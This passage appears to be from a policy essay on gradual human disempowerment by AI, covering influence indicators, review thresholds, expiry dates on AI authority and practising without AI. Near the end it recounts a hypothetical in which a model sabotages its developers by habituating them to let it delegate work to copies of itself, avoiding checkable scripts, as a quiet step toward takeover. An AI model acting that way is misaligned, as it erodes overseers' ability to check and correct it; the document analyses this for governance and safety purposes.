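The "Pacing the Frontier" letter of July 2026 has similar limits. In it, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development. They pointed out that each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. They did not ask for a stop or a pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* describes the request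 as preparation for later coordination, not a call to change the pace now.

Tools that let countries check one another's AI development could still help with gradual disempowerment. Countries that had them might find it easier to agree on other limits, such as keeping people in command of their armies, and so remove some of the competitive pressure to hand over work to AI. But the tools would measure how fast AI companies were progressing, not whether officials could still run a service without AI.

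The letter is also an example of the influence people might lose, because AI companies would have much less reason to listen to these employees after automating their jobs.

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which Sam Altman and Greg Brockman wrote with the company, favours lasting limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. A permanent limit wouldn't depend on anyone spotting the right moment to act, and it might do a great deal to prevent a sudden takeover. But employers will replace people with any AI that does the job better or more cheaply, so if the limit were set well above human ability, most of the argument for expecting gradual disempowerment would still hold.

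### Measuring people's influence

Measures against gradual disempowerment have to operate in ordinary years, when no company has just trained a new model. Kulveit and colleagues suggest starting by regularly measuring how much influence people have. The table lists some of their proposed indicators and how each could go wrong.

| Indicator | What it might detect | How someone could game it | Main cost |
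|---|---|---|---|
| AI's share of GDP, counted separately from labour and capital | Production moving from people to AI | Record AI's work as the output of the staff who supervise it | New accounting rules for every firm |
| Share of big companies' major decisions that AI mainly makes, and how much AI spends unsupervised | Managers giving up control before anyone loses a job | Have a manager sign everything | Audits of confidential decisions |
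| Share of popular content that AI mainly creates | People losing their part in making culture | Put a person's name on AI's work | Large, repeated samples of what people read and watch |
| Complexity of laws | Laws becoming too hard for people to understand | Pass short laws that leave the details to an AI system | Small |
| How far elections and consultations change results | Votes and objections losing their effect | Consult people only on questions that hardly matter | Years of research |

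They also want researchers to track how influence in one area turns into influence in another, such as through AI's role in lobbying. This would make the indicators harder to game, because someone would have to fake several of them consistently. For example, a company can have a manager sign all of its AI's decisions, but if he signs 400 in an eight-hour day, an auditor can see from the timestamps that he spent little more than a minute on each.

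All of the indicators are hard to interpret because people might give up influence for good reasons. Kulveit and colleagues say researchers still need a way to distinguish AI that adds to what people can do from AI that displaces them. Until they have one, a change in an indicator should lead to an investigation rather than an automatic ban.

### Fixing thresholds in advance

People who compare each year only with the last can miss a large change, so it helps to decide beforehand how much total change should trigger a review. Suppose a ministry has 100 officials who can decide a benefit claim without AI, and their number falls by 4% a year. After 20 years only 44 remain, but a rule requiring a review after any yearly fall of more than 10% would never have applied. A rule requiring a review when the number drops below 75 would apply in year eight.

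The easiest way to game a threshold is to change what gets counted. If the ministry starts counting officials who can decide a claim with an AI-written checklist, the number may jump back to 95. Whoever keeps the figures should publish the old measure alongside the new one for several years. It would also help if the figures were kept by an auditor who doesn't report to the minister.

The main drawback is that some reviews will be unnecessary. The ministry may have stopped training people to decide claims by hand because the AI makes fewer mistakes and anyone could learn the old method in a month. Reviewers have to be free to reach that conclusion. But a minister who can ignore every warning probably will, so the rule should also specify what happens after a review. For example, the ministry might have to stop handing over new kinds of decisions until parliament had voted on the review.

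### Expiry dates on delegated authority

If an AI system's authority has an expiry date, it ends unless someone organises to renew it, whereas normally it continues until someone organises to take it back. A council might let AI allocate housing for three years, after which people would do the job again unless the councillors voted to continue. This could help when residents agree that something is wrong but each waits for the others to act.

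Governments already put expiry dates on other powers. The British Parliament has to pass a new act every five years to keep the armed forces in existence, a practice that dates back to the limits it placed on the Crown in 1689. In the United States, Congress put expiry dates on several surveillance powers in the Patriot Act of 2001. It renewed them repeatedly, and the main ones stayed in force until 2020, apart from a lapse of about a day in 2015. An expiry date therefore keeps a power open to challenge, but legislators may keep renewing it for a long time.

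A renewal vote would show whether anyone could still explain what the AI system does and what would replace it. A council that wanted to avoid these questions could combine fifty renewals into one vote, or set the contract to expire in the week when tenants are due to move in. Renewal votes would also take up councillors' time and probably raise prices, since a supplier that might lose the contract in three years would want more money up front. Their biggest weakness is that a council can credibly refuse to renew only if it can run the service some other way.

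### Practising without AI

A council can switch the AI off for a while to find out whether it has another way to run the service. The US Naval Academy faced a similar question about satellite navigation. It stopped teaching officers to navigate by the stars in the late 1990s, then started again in 2015, partly because an enemy might disable GPS.

A full week without AI would be a realistic test for a ministry, but it would delay payments to people who need them. The ministry could instead have people decide a random 2% of claims all year. If it receives 10,000 claims a week, people would decide 200 of them. At two hours each, this would take 400 hours a week, or about 11 full-time caseworkers. The ministry would keep a small group of people who knew the job, and it could compare their decisions with the AI's. It would still need to switch the AI off completely from time to time, because 11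 people who can decide 200 claims a week may not be able to organise the work on the other 9,800.

Managers could game these exercises by warning staff in advance, choosing a quiet week or bringing back retired caseworkers. An auditor could prevent most of this by choosing the date and keeping it secret until that morning.

Unplanned interruptions don't always show whether an organisation can manage without AI. Fortune (2026) reports that customers lost all access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks because of export controls. An organisation that switched to another company's model during those weeks learned that it could manage without Anthropic, but it was still relying on AI.

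### Where the two kinds of vigilance overlap

Practising without AI would also help in a sudden takeover. Officials might have to switch off every AI system in a ministry within an hour, perhaps on uncertain evidence. They would be much more willing to do so if they had paid everyone by hand that spring.

Both problems also call for good records of how AI systems work and what people allow them to do. Discussing how AI might sabotage its developers' decisions, Duvenaud imagined a model that gets people used to letting it delegate work to copies of itself instead of writing scripts that a trusted model could check. He wrote that habits like this might be the decisive steps in a takeover but would look fairly innocent at the time. A company with no hostile AI could fall into the same habit for convenience. In either case, someone who noticed the habit early could insist on the scripts without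 first proving what the model intended.

Safety work focused on one period and work on gradual disempowerment conflict most directly over how to use AI. Cotra's plan for crunch time would put huge amounts of AI labour into safety research, because people alone would be too slow. If the AI then produces more research than people can follow, a company's safety staff will approve work they don't understand. Having people check a random sample would help. But checking everything could take so long that a less careful company gets ahead, and there may be no pace that avoids both dangers.

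Safety efforts focused on one period may also conflict with efforts to prevent gradual disempowerment over who has power. To stop a dangerous training run, a government needs the authority to act quickly, often on secret information. People who worry about gradual disempowerment want many people and institutions to keep the ability to say no. Amodei suggests a well-defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary decisions about which models to block. A parliament could also put an expiry date on emergency powers, so that officials would have to justify them again after crunch time.

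Competition for staff is probably less serious. Michael Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, reports that Anthropic is moving more than 100 people to alignment, security and safeguards, including several senior leaders of its work on making AI more capable. Few of them would otherwise have spent the year studying questions such as whether town councils can write their own budgets without AI. Auditors, statisticians and retired officials could do that research, and the urgent part is fairly inexpensive. This year, a national auditor could ask every public body which of its services it could run for a week without AI, test a few of the answers, and keep the results for whoever repeats the exercise in 2036.
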